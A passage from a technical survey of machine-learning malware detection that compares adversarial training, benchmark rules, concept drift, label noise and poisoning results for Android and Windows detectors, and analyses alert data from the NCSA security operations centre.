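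They then tested the detectors with two realistic attacks: Pierazzi's, which uses full knowledge of the detector, and EvadeDroid, which relies only on the detector's verdicts on submitted apps. Both started from 1,000 malicious apps that the detectors had caught. The next table gives F1 on undisguised apps from DREBIN20 before and after adversarial training.

| Features and model | Changes allowed in training | Ordinary | Trained on PGD | Trained on JSMA | Trained on Pierazzi's attack |
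|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, neural network | 50 | 88.9% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% |
| DREBIN, linear | 100 | 86.1% | 72.6% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| DREBIN, decision tree | 70 | 81.4% | 79.4% | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| RAMDA, neural network | 90 | 82.8% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| RAMDA, linear | 25 | 71.3% | 51.8% | 54.6% | 70.9% |
| RAMDA, decision tree | 75 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 72.3% | 77.5% |

On DREBIN features, the neural network stayed near 89% whichever attack it was trained on, while the linear model lost 13.5 points when trained on PGD. A linear model has one weight per feature, so correcting its score for one disguised app changes the score of every app with the same features. A neural network can weigh a feature differently depending on the app's other features.

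Robust accuracy after training is a poor guide to what the training achieved, because some ordinary detectors already resist an attack better than others. Bostani and colleagues therefore calculate a relative gain. If $R_v$ is the ordinary detector's robust accuracy and $R_h$ the hardened detector's, both in per cent, then

$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{R_h - R_v}{100 - R_v}\times 100$$

If training raises a detector's detection rate for disguised malware from 20% to 60%, it gains 40 of the 80 points available, a relative gain of 50%. A rise from 70% to 85% is also a relative gain of 50%, although the second detector misses 15% of disguised malware and the first misses 40%. Relative gain is useful for comparing training methods, but a customer choosing a detector needs the absolute figures. The measure also excludes false alarms, so a detector that learned to flag every app would have a relative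 gain of 100%.

Adversarial training was generally more effective with RAMDA's compact features than with DREBIN's. Bostani's team trained 20 networks on JSMA with each feature set, varying the limit on the number of changes. Against Pierazzi's attack, 17 of the RAMDA networks scored above 50%, compared with 12 of the DREBIN networks. Without adversarial training, however, the RAMDA network's F1 is six points lower than the DREBIN network's.

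Small differences between settings may mean little. When the team raised the limit for a decision tree trained on PGD from 50 changes to 55, its robust accuracy against Pierazzi's attack fell from 58.1% to 18.8%. At 60 changes, it rose to 49.2%. Training about 1,000 models took more than six months, so the team fixed the random seed instead of repeating each run. The results are therefore reproducible, but it is unclear how much they would change with a different seed.

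### Whether training examples must be realistic

In Rubik, training a neural network with DREBIN features on one realistic attack gave it almost no protection against another. After training on Pierazzi's attack, its robust accuracy was 63.6% against that attack and 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA, which is not designed to produce working apps, gave 59.3% against Pierazzi's attack and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. Bostani and colleagues label these figures as robust accuracy "gained" from training, so they may be improvements over the network without adversarial training rather than totals, but the finding holds either way.

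Earlier teams had reached different conclusions. By Bostani's account, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that detectors trained on realistic examples resist realistic attacks better than those trained on unrealistic ones. Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, studied detectors that read a program's raw bytes, and found that unrealistic examples can give adequate robustness but make the detector considerably worse on undisguised files. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, favoured realistic examples for both robustness and performance on undisguised files. Four of that paper's authors also worked on Rubik, where they now question part of their earlier conclusion.

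There is a good argument for using realistic examples in adversarial training. Unrealistic ones train the detector on combinations of features that no working app can have, which can distort how it classifies real apps. Rubik's F1 scores support this argument in the case of linear models and decision trees. Training on Pierazzi's attack never lowered their scores by more than two points, while training on PGD lowered them by up to 19.5. For neural networks, the difference between the two attacks was small.

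The argument is weaker as a guide to robustness, because a realistic attack makes only the changes its own method allows. Another attack can easily use different features when there are thousands, as in DREBIN. EvadeDroid and Pierazzi's attack overlap more with RAMDA, which has only 379. A linear model trained on EvadeDroid had a robust accuracy of 31.7% against Pierazzi's attack with RAMDA features, but only 0.5% with DREBIN's. Neural networks trained on EvadeDroid with RAMDA features resisted both attacks well.

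*DroidBreaker* gives a reason to doubt that "realistic" examples are very realistic. Scano and colleagues found that Pierazzi's program greatly underestimated the side effects of the code it copied. For DREBIN, it predicted 5 changed features on average, but the actual average was 20.7. Bostani's team generated its training examples as lists of feature changes, without building each app. If those lists omit the same side effects, the network trained on disguises that differ from those the attack would produce.

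On this evidence, a team that uses a neural network with many sparse features has little reason to train on realistic examples, which are slow to generate, and a team that uses a linear model probably shouldn't train on PGD at all. Testing still requires realistic attacks, and more than one of them. Bostani's team found that networks trained on PGD usually resisted Pierazzi's attack better than they resisted EvadeDroid, even though EvadeDroid uses much less information about the detector.

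### How much of the cost falls on harmless apps

Rubik's F1 scores don't distinguish missed malware from false alarms. In a test set of 1,000 malicious apps and 9,000 harmless ones, about the proportion in Rubik, a detector that catches 57% of the malware with no false alarms has an F1 of about 72.6%, the linear model's score after training. A detector that catches all the malware but also flags 754 harmless apps, an FPR of 8.4%, has the same F1. An antivirus maker could not sell the second detector because it flags too many harmless apps, but might accept the first.

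Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, report the two kinds of error separately. They trained neural networks with published defences on MalScan, a collection of 23,196 Android apps from 2011 to 2018, about half of them malicious. They then attacked the networks with σ-binary, their own method, which uses full knowledge of the detector.

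Most attacks of this kind find the direction in which the detector's score falls fastest and produce fractional changes, such as adding 0.3 of a permission. A permission is either present or absent, so the attack has to round these changes, and rounding can make the evasion fail. σ-binary makes the most influential changes first and stops when the app gets past the detector, so it succeeds with fewer changes.

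| Detector | FPR | Undisguised malware missed | Caught after up to 10 changes | Caught after up to 50 changes | Caught with no limit on changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.13% | 2.13% | 5.25% | 0% | 0% |
| AT-rFGSM | 6.45% | 1.13% | 48.65% | 7.99% | 0.55% |
| AT-MaxMA | 9.61% | 0.77% | 76.68% | 34.83% | 3.38% |
| PAD-SMA | 10.43% | 0.81% | 63.66% | 10.21% | 5.44% |
| ICNN | 10.63% | 2.00% | 5.25% | 0% | 0% |

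AT-rFGSM trains on one attack and AT-MaxMA on a mixture of attacks. PAD-SMA also trains on a mixture but adds a second model that checks for signs of tampering. ICNN has the same type of second model but no adversarial training. In the figures for PAD-SMA and ICNN, every app that the second model flags counts as malicious.

AT-MaxMA gives the best protection against small disguises, but it flags three times as many harmless apps as the ordinary network. Among 100,000 harmless apps and 1,000 malicious ones, it would raise about 6,480 more false alarms than the ordinary network. It would also catch about 14 more malicious apps if none were disguised, or one for every 480 extra false alarms, and about 714 more if all were disguised with up to ten changes, or one for every nine. Whether the training is worth the extra false alarms therefore depends heavily on how common disguised malware is,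 which none of these experiments measures.

Part of AT-MaxMA's robustness could come from flagging more apps, as with the neural networks in the 2019 contest. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi didn't set the detectors to the same FPR, so their results can't rule this out. But a high FPR alone doesn't make a detector robust, since ICNN flags even more harmless apps and resists the attack no better than the ordinary network.

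PAD-SMA shows how much a robustness claim depends on the attacks used to test it. Its designers had tested it against 15 attacks without limits on the number of changes, and its accuracy stayed above 83%. The σ-binary attack reduced this to about 5%. Even a version of PGD got 80% of malware past PAD-SMA after Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tuned it and improved its rounding. When the attacker didn't know about PAD-SMA's second model, however, only 3.3% of disguised apps got through. Keeping that model secret would therefore help a great deal until attackers found out about it.

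PAD-SMA can also set suspicious apps aside for further analysis. This lowers its FPR from 10.43% to 7.86%, but it sets aside 4.56% of all apps even when nobody is attacking. Some of the apps that would have been false alarms therefore still have to be examined.

σ-binary changes features and doesn't build apps, so its success rates are upper limits on what an attacker could achieve with the same feature changes. *DroidBreaker* suggests that real attacks can come close to such limits, at least for linear detectors. On DREBIN and Sec-SVM it needed no more changes than an attack that worked only on the features. Scano's team didn't test it on the adversarially trained networks in Jafari's study.

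### A benchmark with a limit on false alarms

The Robust Android Malware Detection benchmark deals with unequal false positive rates by admitting only detectors with a low rate. The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a research network, created the benchmark and ran it as a competition in 2025. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the rules and the winning entry.

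Contestants train on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, with nine harmless apps for each malicious one. In the first track, a detector is eliminated if it flags more than 1% of 5,000 harmless apps from 2020 to 2022. The organisers then measure how many of 1,250 malicious apps it catches before any attack and after attacks that change up to 25, 50 and 100 features. The attacker knows the features and can check the detector's score without limit. The detector with the highest recall after attacks of up to 100 changes wins. The second track has the same limit on false positives, but the attacker alters the apps themselves and knows nothing about the detector.

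Under these rules, a contestant can't win by flagging nearly everything. Every detector in Jafari's table, including the ordinary network, would fail at the thresholds used there, although those figures come from other data. But the 1% limit gives contestants little reason to go much lower, because the FPR otherwise matters only as the last tie-breaker. Antivirus products may need a rate of 0.01%, a hundred times lower, which is too low to measure with 5,000 harmless apps.

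The winning detector, DeepTrust, uses two neural networks that had different amounts of adversarial training. If the network with more of this training classifies an app as malicious with high confidence, that result is final. Otherwise the app goes to the second network, which raises fewer false alarms, and an anomaly detector helps determine whether to accept that network's classification. Unresolved cases go back to the first network. An attacker who sees only the final score can't easily tell which network produced it.

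DeepTrust kept its false positive rate below 1% and beat the next-best entry by up to 266% in the first track and 217% in the second. These margins are relative, so a 266% lead could mean 36.6% against 10% or 73.2% against 20%.

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also tested adversarial training on its own, and found that it harmed performance on undisguised apps much less than Jafari and Shameli-Sendi had reported. With most settings, recall and the FPR on these apps were about the same as for an ordinary network. The best settings roughly tripled the share of disguised malware caught, with an FPR below 2%. That FPR might still exceed the competition's limit, which the team had relaxed for this experiment. The most aggressive settings reduced recall on undisguised malware to below 50%. The two studies may disagree partly because harmless apps made up nine tenths of the training data here and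 about half in MalScan.

The benchmark's third track measures how well detectors keep performing as apps change between 2020 and 2022. It has no FPR limit and no attack, so even a detector that does well in every track hasn't been tested by the benchmark on new apps and disguises together. *DroidBreaker*'s results on ELSA data don't fill that gap, because they cover only detectors without adversarial training. *REPLICANT* (2026), which trains an attack program by trial and error, suggests that the two problems interact, because updating an adversarially trained detector on newer apps restored the performance it had lost over time but made it easier to evade.

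## Malware detectors over time: new software, late labels and wrong labels

Malware detectors face concept drift because software companies release new kinds of program and malware authors rewrite their code, often to escape detection. Some authors upload early versions of their malware to public scanning services and keep changing it until no product flags it, as Saul, Chia and colleagues point out in *Trident* (2026).

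A detector can age quickly. When boosted decision trees were trained on the first month of the BODMAS collection of Windows files and tested on the following twelve months, their F1 score fell from 0.975 to about 0.91. Averaged over the year, recall was 93.6% and the false positive rate (FPR) was 0.10%. A version updated every month had a recall of 95.8% and an FPR of 0.08%, which suggests that aging made this detector miss more malware but added few false alarms.

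### Testing without knowledge of the future

Splitting the data at random into training and test sets hides this ageing, an error Arp and colleagues call temporal snooping. Suppose a new malware family appears in October and the dataset contains 100 variants of it. If researchers put a random 80% of all files in the training set, the detector trains on about 80 of the variants and only has to recognise the other 20, which are probably very similar. A real detector trained in September would have to recognise all 100 without having trained on any of them. New families are common enough for this to matter. Li, Akil and Bertino report in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) that, in a collection of Windows malware from 2024, between 27% and 50% of each month's families had been absent the month before.

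TESSERACT, a set of three testing rules with software to apply them, appeared in 2019 as a remedy. *Impact of “TESSERACT”* (McFadden, Kan and colleagues), a retrospective by its creators, says that earlier scores of up to 99% were often inflated.

- **Train on the past.** Every training file must be older than every test file.
- **Keep each test period consistent.** The harmless and malicious files in a test period must come from the same dates. If the malware is from 2018 and the harmless apps are from 2014, a detector can separate them by signs of age, such as which Android functions they use.
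- **Use a realistic share of malware.** A detector with 90% recall and a 1% FPR has an F1 of 0.94 if half the test files are malicious, 0.90 if a tenth are, and 0.62 if a hundredth are.

TESSERACT also summarises performance over several test periods in one number, the area under time (AUT). If $P_k$ is the score in period $k$ and there are $N$ periods, then

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{P_k+P_{k+1}}{2}$$

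The AUT formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results. With F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the pairs average 0.85 and 0.70, so the AUT is 0.775. This is slightly higher than the plain average of 0.767 because the first and last periods count half as much as the middle one.

A detector that scored 0.775 in every period would have the same AUT, and so would one that improved from 0.6 to 0.9. A report of the AUT therefore needs to include the individual scores, especially the latest, which best indicate how the detector would do next month.

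TESSERACT also lets a detector leave a file unclassified and set it aside for an analyst to inspect. These files don't count towards AUT, so a detector can keep a high score by setting aside the hardest files. The software reports how many files it sets aside in each period, and a rising number is an early sign of drift.

Researchers have been slow to adopt the rules. By September 2024 the original paper had 415 citations, but McFadden and colleagues list only 78 citing papers that removed at least one of the biases. Of these, 27 removed both the timing errors and the unrealistic share of malware.

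### Labels that arrive late and change

A detector needs labels for recent files to keep up with drift. Researchers usually take them from antivirus votes on VirusTotal, which change as vendors analyse new malware and withdraw false alarms. Labels can take from weeks to several months to settle, according to earlier research cited in *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose a file is labeled malicious if it gets at least five votes, and a new program gets two votes on its first day and fourteen a month later. A team that collects labels on the first day and treats everything below five votes as harmless will train its detector to classify the program as harmless. The files in EMBER2024's challenge set have a similar history.

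The newest files are the most useful for keeping a detector current, but their labels are the least reliable. Labels improve with time, but the detector becomes more out of date while it waits for them.

### What a small labelling budget buys

An analyst can label only about 80 new files a day, according to Amalapuram and colleagues. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025, which would take more than 56,000 analysts to label at that rate. When analysts can label only a small share of files, active learning has the detector select the ones whose labels should help it most. Analysts label those, and the detector retrains with them.

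Amalapuram's team tried selecting the files that least resembled anything already labelled, from months whose labels the team already knew. Most of the selected files were harmless, and training on them made the detector worse. The team's own method, SEED, instead picks files close to labelled examples, half of them near harmless ones and half near malicious ones.

SEED also learns from unlabelled files. For each one, it looks for a labelled file that the model represents similarly and trains the model to classify both alike. If it finds no close match, it ignores the unlabelled file.

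The team compared SEED with HCL, an earlier method that groups similar malware together and sends analysts the files with the least certain predictions. The next table shows results for AndroZoo, a collection of about 100,000 Android apps from 2019 to 2021. The methods trained on the first year and then received a fixed number of new labels each month. The score is an AUT based on the area under the precision-recall curve for malware from the later months.

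| Method | Share of first year labelled | 50 new labels a month | 150 a month | 250 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCL | 100% | 0.807 | 0.872 | 0.907 |
| HCL | 20% | 0.536 | 0.821 | 0.847 |
| SEED | 20% | 0.839 | 0.855 | 0.878 |

With only 50 labels a month, covering less than 2% of the month's apps, SEED beat even the version of HCL that had every label for the first year. Increasing the number to 250 raised SEED's score by only 0.04, compared with 0.31 for the version of HCL that had 20% of the early labels. But on APIGraph, the larger Android collection from 2012 to 2018, that version of HCL scored higher than SEED at every budget.

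These scores don't depend on a threshold, so they don't show how many false alarms the detectors would raise. Having too few labels can make a low FPR impractical. Li and colleagues chose 500 labels a month for their Windows detector because, with fewer, a low FPR required a threshold so close to the maximum score that the detector was unusable. An analyst who labels 80 files a day would need more than six working days to label 500.

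Retraining less often is another way to save effort. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) retrained their models only when the files showed signs of change, which a program can check without labels. This was only slightly less accurate than retraining at regular intervals, and far fewer models needed retraining.

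Saul and colleagues avoided retraining by relying on malware's behaviour, which changes more slowly than a file's easily altered appearance because the malware still has to do its harm. The team ran files in a sandbox and had a language model write detection rules from the recorded behaviour, then discarded every rule that flagged a harmless training file. Their system, Trident, takes a majority vote among these rules, boosted trees and the language model's own verdict. Its F1 was 0.975 at both the start and the end of the year, and its average FPR was 0.03%. The check on harmless files was essential because the language model alone flagged 8.8% of them.

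### What wrong labels do

Amalapuram and colleagues flipped between 10% and 80% of the labels to measure the effect of wrong ones. SEED stores labelled examples and retrains on them in later months, so a wrong label can do damage repeatedly. The team's remedy is to hold back new examples for one, three or eleven months and then retrain with the corrected labels. These are the results for APIGraph with 5% of the early data labelled.

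| Labels flipped | Score with wrong labels | Corrected after 1 month | Corrected after 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.843 | 0.902 | 0.887 |
| 20% | 0.683 | 0.895 | 0.889 |
| 40% | 0.359 | 0.893 | 0.875 |
| 60% | 0.153 | 0.888 | 0.855 |
| 80% | 0.076 | 0.877 | 0.852 |

The paper calls the malware in this test "unseen", meaning that it comes from later months, not necessarily from new families. Without flipped labels, SEED scored 0.910 with 100 new labels a month. About a tenth of the apps are malicious, so a detector that ranked them at random would score about 0.10. At 80% noise, SEED scored lower than that, as expected when most of its new labels are wrong.

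Noise did much less harm on BODMAS, where the score fell from 0.779 with 10% of labels flipped to 0.647 with 80%. BODMAS's larger share of malware may explain part of the difference. If 10 of 100 apps are malicious and a fifth of the labels in each group are flipped, 8 malicious apps and 18 harmless ones end up labelled "malicious", so more than two thirds of those labels are wrong. In BODMAS about 43% of the files are malicious, and the same noise would make only a quarter of the "malicious" labels wrong. BODMAS also had only seven later months in which errors could build up, compared with 35 for APIGraph.

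The recovery in the table is a best case, because the experiment supplies correct labels after the delay. On VirusTotal, some malware stays labeled harmless permanently because too few products ever detect it. The experiment also can't show how long a team should wait for labels. Its labels are as accurate after one month as after eleven, so waiting longer has only disadvantages.

### Half a per cent of the training files

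Random label errors do harm, but an attacker may be able to cause systematic errors, which are worse. If disguised malware evades the products that supply the labels, it enters the training data labeled as harmless. This is a form of data poisoning that doesn't require access to the training system.

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, tested how much mislabelling a detector can tolerate. The claim that mislabelling 0.5% of training files can badly degrade a malware classifier comes from this paper. They ran real Windows malware through five programs that alter files to evade detection, and kept at most one altered version of each original. This produced 77,943 files, 44,347 sorted by malware family and 33,596 by type, such as spyware.

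The detector trained on EMBER's 2018 edition failed to flag 72,450 of the 77,943 altered files, but it had already missed many of the originals, so it would be wrong to call all the altered files evasive. Of the 43,954 originals it had caught, 41,680 (about 95%) got past it after alteration. Most of the leading antivirus products on VirusTotal resisted the alterations fairly well.

To test poisoning, Košťál and Jureček trained boosted trees on ordinary malware, harmless files and some of the altered malware. They varied the altered files' share of the training data from 0.1% to 20%, and the proportion of altered files labelled harmless from 0% to 100%. This gave 99 combinations for each of the two collections.

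With the family collection, a detector trained without altered files missed 26.1% of the altered malware in the test. When altered files labelled harmless made up 0.5% of the training data, it missed 92.8%. Its F1 on ordinary files was 0.996 in both cases, and fell only to 0.991 when the mislabelled files made up 20% of the training data. A team that tested its detector only on ordinary files would therefore not have noticed the damage.

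This is probably because the altered files resemble one another. Some of the programs that alter them insert material from the same harmless applications, so a few hundred mislabelled examples can train a detector to treat that material as a sign of safety. CylancePROTECT similarly treated text from games as a sign of safety.

When at most a tenth of the files added to the training data had the wrong label, the detector generally caught more altered malware than before, as in adversarial training, but it caught less when a fifth or more were wrong. A team that collects altered malware to harden its detector could therefore weaken the detector by relying on antivirus votes for the labels.

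The 92.8% figure comes from a setting that favoured the attacker. Every added file had the wrong label, which would require disguises that fool most of the products voting. The files in the family collection were also very similar to one another, and a detector trained on them caught only 27.5% of the malware in the type collection. The type collection is more varied, and the detector missed 72.9% of altered files there even before any poisoning, so its performance had less room to get worse. The files had no reliable dates, so the researchers couldn't follow TESSERACT's first rule. They also didn't check that the altered malware still worked.

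### Whether older detectors are easier to evade

Detectors miss more malware as they age, even when nobody disguises the malware. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tests whether disguises also become more effective against an ageing detector, using Android apps from 2008 to 2020 and seven kinds of model. Some models used static features, meaning the permissions an app requests and the kinds of request it will answer. Others used dynamic features, which count the system calls an app makes while running. The researchers tested each model on apps from its training year and from other years, and compared the results with those of models retrained on all earlier years.

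They created the disguises using a simple substitute model, then tested them on the real models. We can learn almost nothing from one of their two attacks, because rounding its changes to valid feature values removed nearly all of them. The other, FGSM, changes the features in a single step in the direction that most increases the substitute's error.

As the gap between training and test years grew, accuracy on apps disguised with FGSM fell further below its same-year level. The rank correlation between the gap and the drop was between 0.56 and 0.76, depending on the features and on whether the apps had run on a phone or an emulator. Accuracy on undisguised apps also fell, so this alone doesn't show that the disguises worked better.

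The attack success rate separates the two effects because it counts only apps that the model classified correctly before the attack. For models with static features and no retraining, the median ratio of the success rate in other years to the rate in the training year was almost exactly 1. Some models trained on the earliest years did become easier to fool, but older models typically made more mistakes of every kind without becoming more vulnerable to the attack.

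Retraining gave mixed results, as the averages for FGSM on real phones show.

| Features | Training data | Accuracy, undisguised | Accuracy, disguised | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | One year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% |
| Static | All earlier years | 87.4% | 61.5% | 23.6% |
| Static | Latest three years | 86.0% | 53.0% | 27.8% |
| Dynamic | One year | 78.2% | 77.3% | 0.2% |
| Dynamic | All earlier years | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.6% |

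With static features, retraining on all earlier years slightly improved accuracy on both kinds of app on average, but the attack succeeded more often. This contradicts the paper's statement that retraining reduces attack success. With dynamic features, retraining lowered accuracy on both kinds of app, and the attack again succeeded more often.

The study's averages are not fully consistent, so differences of a few points deserve little weight. An attack that flips 18.2% of the correct answers of a model with 86.1% accuracy should leave about 70% of its answers correct, but the table lists 59.6%. The attack also changed only feature values, and nobody knows whether working apps could have those values. More than half the apps from real phones were malicious, which breaks TESSERACT's third rule. The study also gives no false positive rate.

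### Updating and hardening together

Li and colleagues studied AdvDA, a Windows detector designed to cope with drift. Each month it trains on a fixed set of labelled files from spring 2024 and 500 newly labelled ones. A second network is trained to tell the old files from the new by AdvDA's internal representation of them, and AdvDA is trained to make this impossible. This should leave the features that old and new malware share. The researchers updated AdvDA five times and tested each version on the following month's malware.

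AdvDA, which turns each file into an image, was tested against two attacks. The white-box attack, PGD, changed the image slightly without producing a working program. The black-box attack, MalGuise, changed real programs with access only to the detector's scores.

Without hardening, AdvDA failed against PGD every time, in every month, which shows that a detector can keep up with new malware and still have no protection against a white-box attack. MalGuise evaded the unhardened detector in 12.9% of attempts, but evaded MalConv in more than 90%. The researchers credit AdvDA's image-based design, which tends to smooth over small local changes. They did not test a version without monthly updates, so the results don't show whether updating made AdvDA easier or harder to evade.

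The team then hardened each month's version with adversarial training. The table shows results averaged over the five months and over thresholds set for FPRs of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. "Large" PGD changes are four times the size of "small" ones.

| Detector | Evaded by large PGD changes | Evaded by MalGuise | Recall, undisguised malware | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDA | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
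| Hardened on small PGD changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Hardened on large PGD changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| Hardened on MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Hardened on MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training a detector on small PGD changes cut the evasion rate for changes of that size from 100% to 3.2%, but helped much less against large changes. Hardening against either PGD or MalGuise gave no reliable protection against the other.

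For MalGuise, disguising only the new training files was clearly the better choice. It more than halved evasion with almost no loss of recall. Disguising the old files as well reduced evasion by another two percentage points, but the detector then missed more than half of the undisguised malware it had previously detected. For PGD, however, the old files were worth including, because disguising only the new ones left evasion by small changes at 28.6%.

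The evasion rates apply only to malware that all nine versions in the study had caught before the attack. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the files that were hardest to detect. Some monthly sets were also small, and the smallest had 54 files.

Because the FPR is fixed, the drawback of hardening appears as missed malware. The real FPR may have differed from the chosen one, though, because Li and colleagues set the thresholds on undated harmless files and assumed that harmless software doesn't change over time. In Basciano and colleagues' tests, thresholds set in advance had missed their target FPR.

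Li and colleagues suggest running two detectors, one hardened against PGD and the other against MalGuise, and raising an alarm if either flags a file, but they haven't tested this. Both detectors would need monthly updates. They would also need stricter thresholds, like Incer's pair of monotonic and ordinary detectors.

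## One security operations centre: 115 million alerts in four years

Benchmarks can measure how many files or flows a detector flags, but not what happens when the alarms reach people. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. They obtained 115,617,526 alerts logged by NCSA's security operations centre (SOC) between April 2018 and July 2022, along with reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002, eleven of which happened while those alerts were being logged.

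NCSA has thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. Parts of its network are open, so researchers anywhere in the world can connect to its computers. Other parts are closed and are used for healthcare data or for work with national laboratories. The SOC has nine members.

The alerts in the study come from fixed rules, not a learned detector. The network monitor Zeek records the traffic, and a rule engine raises an alert when the records match a prewritten condition, such as one machine contacting hundreds of others within seconds. Yang and colleagues had no access to alerts from commercial tools or software on individual machines, so the centre's actual total was higher than the study's.

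### What caused the alerts

The SOC logged an average of 134,738 alerts a day up to August 2020 and 24,965 a day from December 2020. The earlier period included a wave of scanning by a botnet. By the later period, the SOC had improved its rules and installed a router that automatically blocks the addresses behind certain alerts. The study doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

Yang and colleagues sorted only the later period's 14.4 million alerts by cause.

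| Cause | Share | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 48.9% | 7.06 million |
| Failed attack attempts | 27.4% | 3.95 million |
| Unknown | 23.7% | 3.42 million |
| Successful attacks | 0.01% | 1,114 |

They counted an alert as a failed attempt if the router had blocked it and they knew of no harmless explanation. To find benign triggers, they reviewed every type of alert with two of the SOC's analysts and accepted only clear cases. Both shares are therefore minimums, since the unknown alerts may include more of each, as well as false alarms and attacks that nobody noticed.

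About 38% of the benign triggers came from outside security companies that NCSA worked with to test its defences. Another 20% came from websites that NCSA hosted under other organisations' names for joint projects, which matched a rule meant to catch compromised machines. Failures in the logging system caused 36%. A logging failure isn't a security event, so these alerts hardly fit the definition of a benign trigger. Without them and other purely informational alerts, benign triggers would make up about 30% of the total.

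A better model would not have removed the benign triggers. A hired tester's scan and a criminal's scan can consist of the same packets, so a model that catches the criminal's scan will also flag the tester's, and both flags correctly describe the traffic. The SOC can tell them apart only if it knows which addresses belong to the testers, and sometimes nobody had recorded this. The most persistent "attacker" in the log, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking router and never documented.

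The NCSA counts are consistent with what practitioners told Alahmadi and colleagues about benign triggers. They also support the complaint in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) that learned alert filters are "end of pipe" solutions, a term from earlier researchers. Such filters process many alerts that more specific rules might never have raised. At NCSA, one change to how the system reports logging failures could have removed 2.6 million alerts.

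### Matching alerts to successful attacks

For each of the eleven attacks, Yang and colleagues took the addresses of the attacker and the compromised machines from the SOC's report and searched that day's alerts for them. Seven attacks had triggered relevant Zeek alerts, and users or other tools discovered the other four. The log entries for two of the seven are missing, which leaves five attacks with surviving alerts.

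| Attack | Related alerts | All alerts that day |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised account, used for scanning | 22 | 163,878 |
| Previously unknown flaw, used for scanning | 18 | 124,154 |
| Open port, used for denial of service | 12 | 17,946 |
| Compromised database server, used for scanning | 1,101 | 17,839 |
| Cryptocurrency mining from an internal account | 1 | 24,921 |

The 0.01% share in the previous table covers only the last three attacks, and 1,101 of its 1,114 alerts come from the database server incident. Without that incident, the share would be about one alert in 1.1 million. The 0.01% share is therefore a poor estimate of how many alerts a typical attack causes.

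In the database attack, in November 2021, the attacker got in through a user name that had no password, and no alert fired. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files to the server and began using it to scan outside computers, which raised the first alert of the attack at 3:44 a.m. An analyst recognised the attack at 7:11 and cut the server off. Yang and colleagues note that the attack could have been hard to detect if the attacker had stayed quiet after breaking in. The same attacker had caused five alerts about a month earlier, but a search limited to the day of the attack would miss them.

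Most of the related alerts in the study recorded noisy activity after a break-in, such as scanning. Attackers who stole a few credentials or meeting notes, or sent a small number of phishing emails, triggered no useful alerts. Seven of the eleven attacks used existing accounts, and logins from other countries are ordinary at a research centre. These attackers didn't need to disguise their traffic, unlike those in the evasion attacks described in earlier sections. A rule that flagged every foreign login might have caught more of them, but it would also have flagged many legitimate researchers.

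Detection was usually fast. Of the 96 attacks since 2002 for which the reports give both a start time and a discovery time, the SOC discovered 66% on the day they began. Attackers delayed some of the other discoveries by scanning very slowly or flooding the network to distract the team. More attacks started outside working hours than during them, but the SOC made most discoveries during the working day, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning.

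Investigating an attack took 53 days on average and 253 days at most. The average covers only the 28 attacks after 2016 with usable dates, and it measures elapsed time, not hours of work. After the database attack, for example, the SOC needed other teams' help to recover a copy of the server, and the recovery took until 23 December. Of the 107 reports that name the analysts, 65% name at least two.

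### Rare combinations of alerts

Yang and colleagues tested whether unusual alerts could point analysts towards successful attacks. They ranked alert types by frequency and gave rarer types higher scores. They then added up the scores of the types each machine triggered each day, counting each type once. A machine that set off a few rare types would therefore score higher than one that set off 1,000 common scanning alerts.

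All three successful attacks from the later period had unusually high scores. Two simpler measures identified fewer of them. The irregularity of a machine's daily alert count picked out only the database attack, and the irregularity of its sequence of alerts missed the denial-of-service attack.

The result is promising, but three attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the study doesn't report how many harmless machines scored as high. Suppose 1,000 machines trigger alerts each day and 1% of them look as unusual as the three attacks. Analysts would have to check ten machines a day, or 5,780 over the 578 days, to find three attacks. The ranking also used frequencies from the whole dataset, whereas a working system would have only past data.

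Before the mining attack, an earlier attacker had mined cryptocurrency without triggering an alert, so the SOC wrote new rules for that activity, and one of them detected the later attack. The alert was probably rare because the rule was new and specific. If so, the rule deserves at least as much credit for the detection as the rarity score.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested a similar idea in a simulated company with 200 employees. Its system combined signals about the same person or machine and gave less weight to rules that fired often. This weighting reduced false positives from 290 to 30 a day, and the system still found 62% of attacks. But when the company installed 300 new harmless programs a day, the system learned to discount alerts about new programs, and its recall on attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

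### How much work the alerts create

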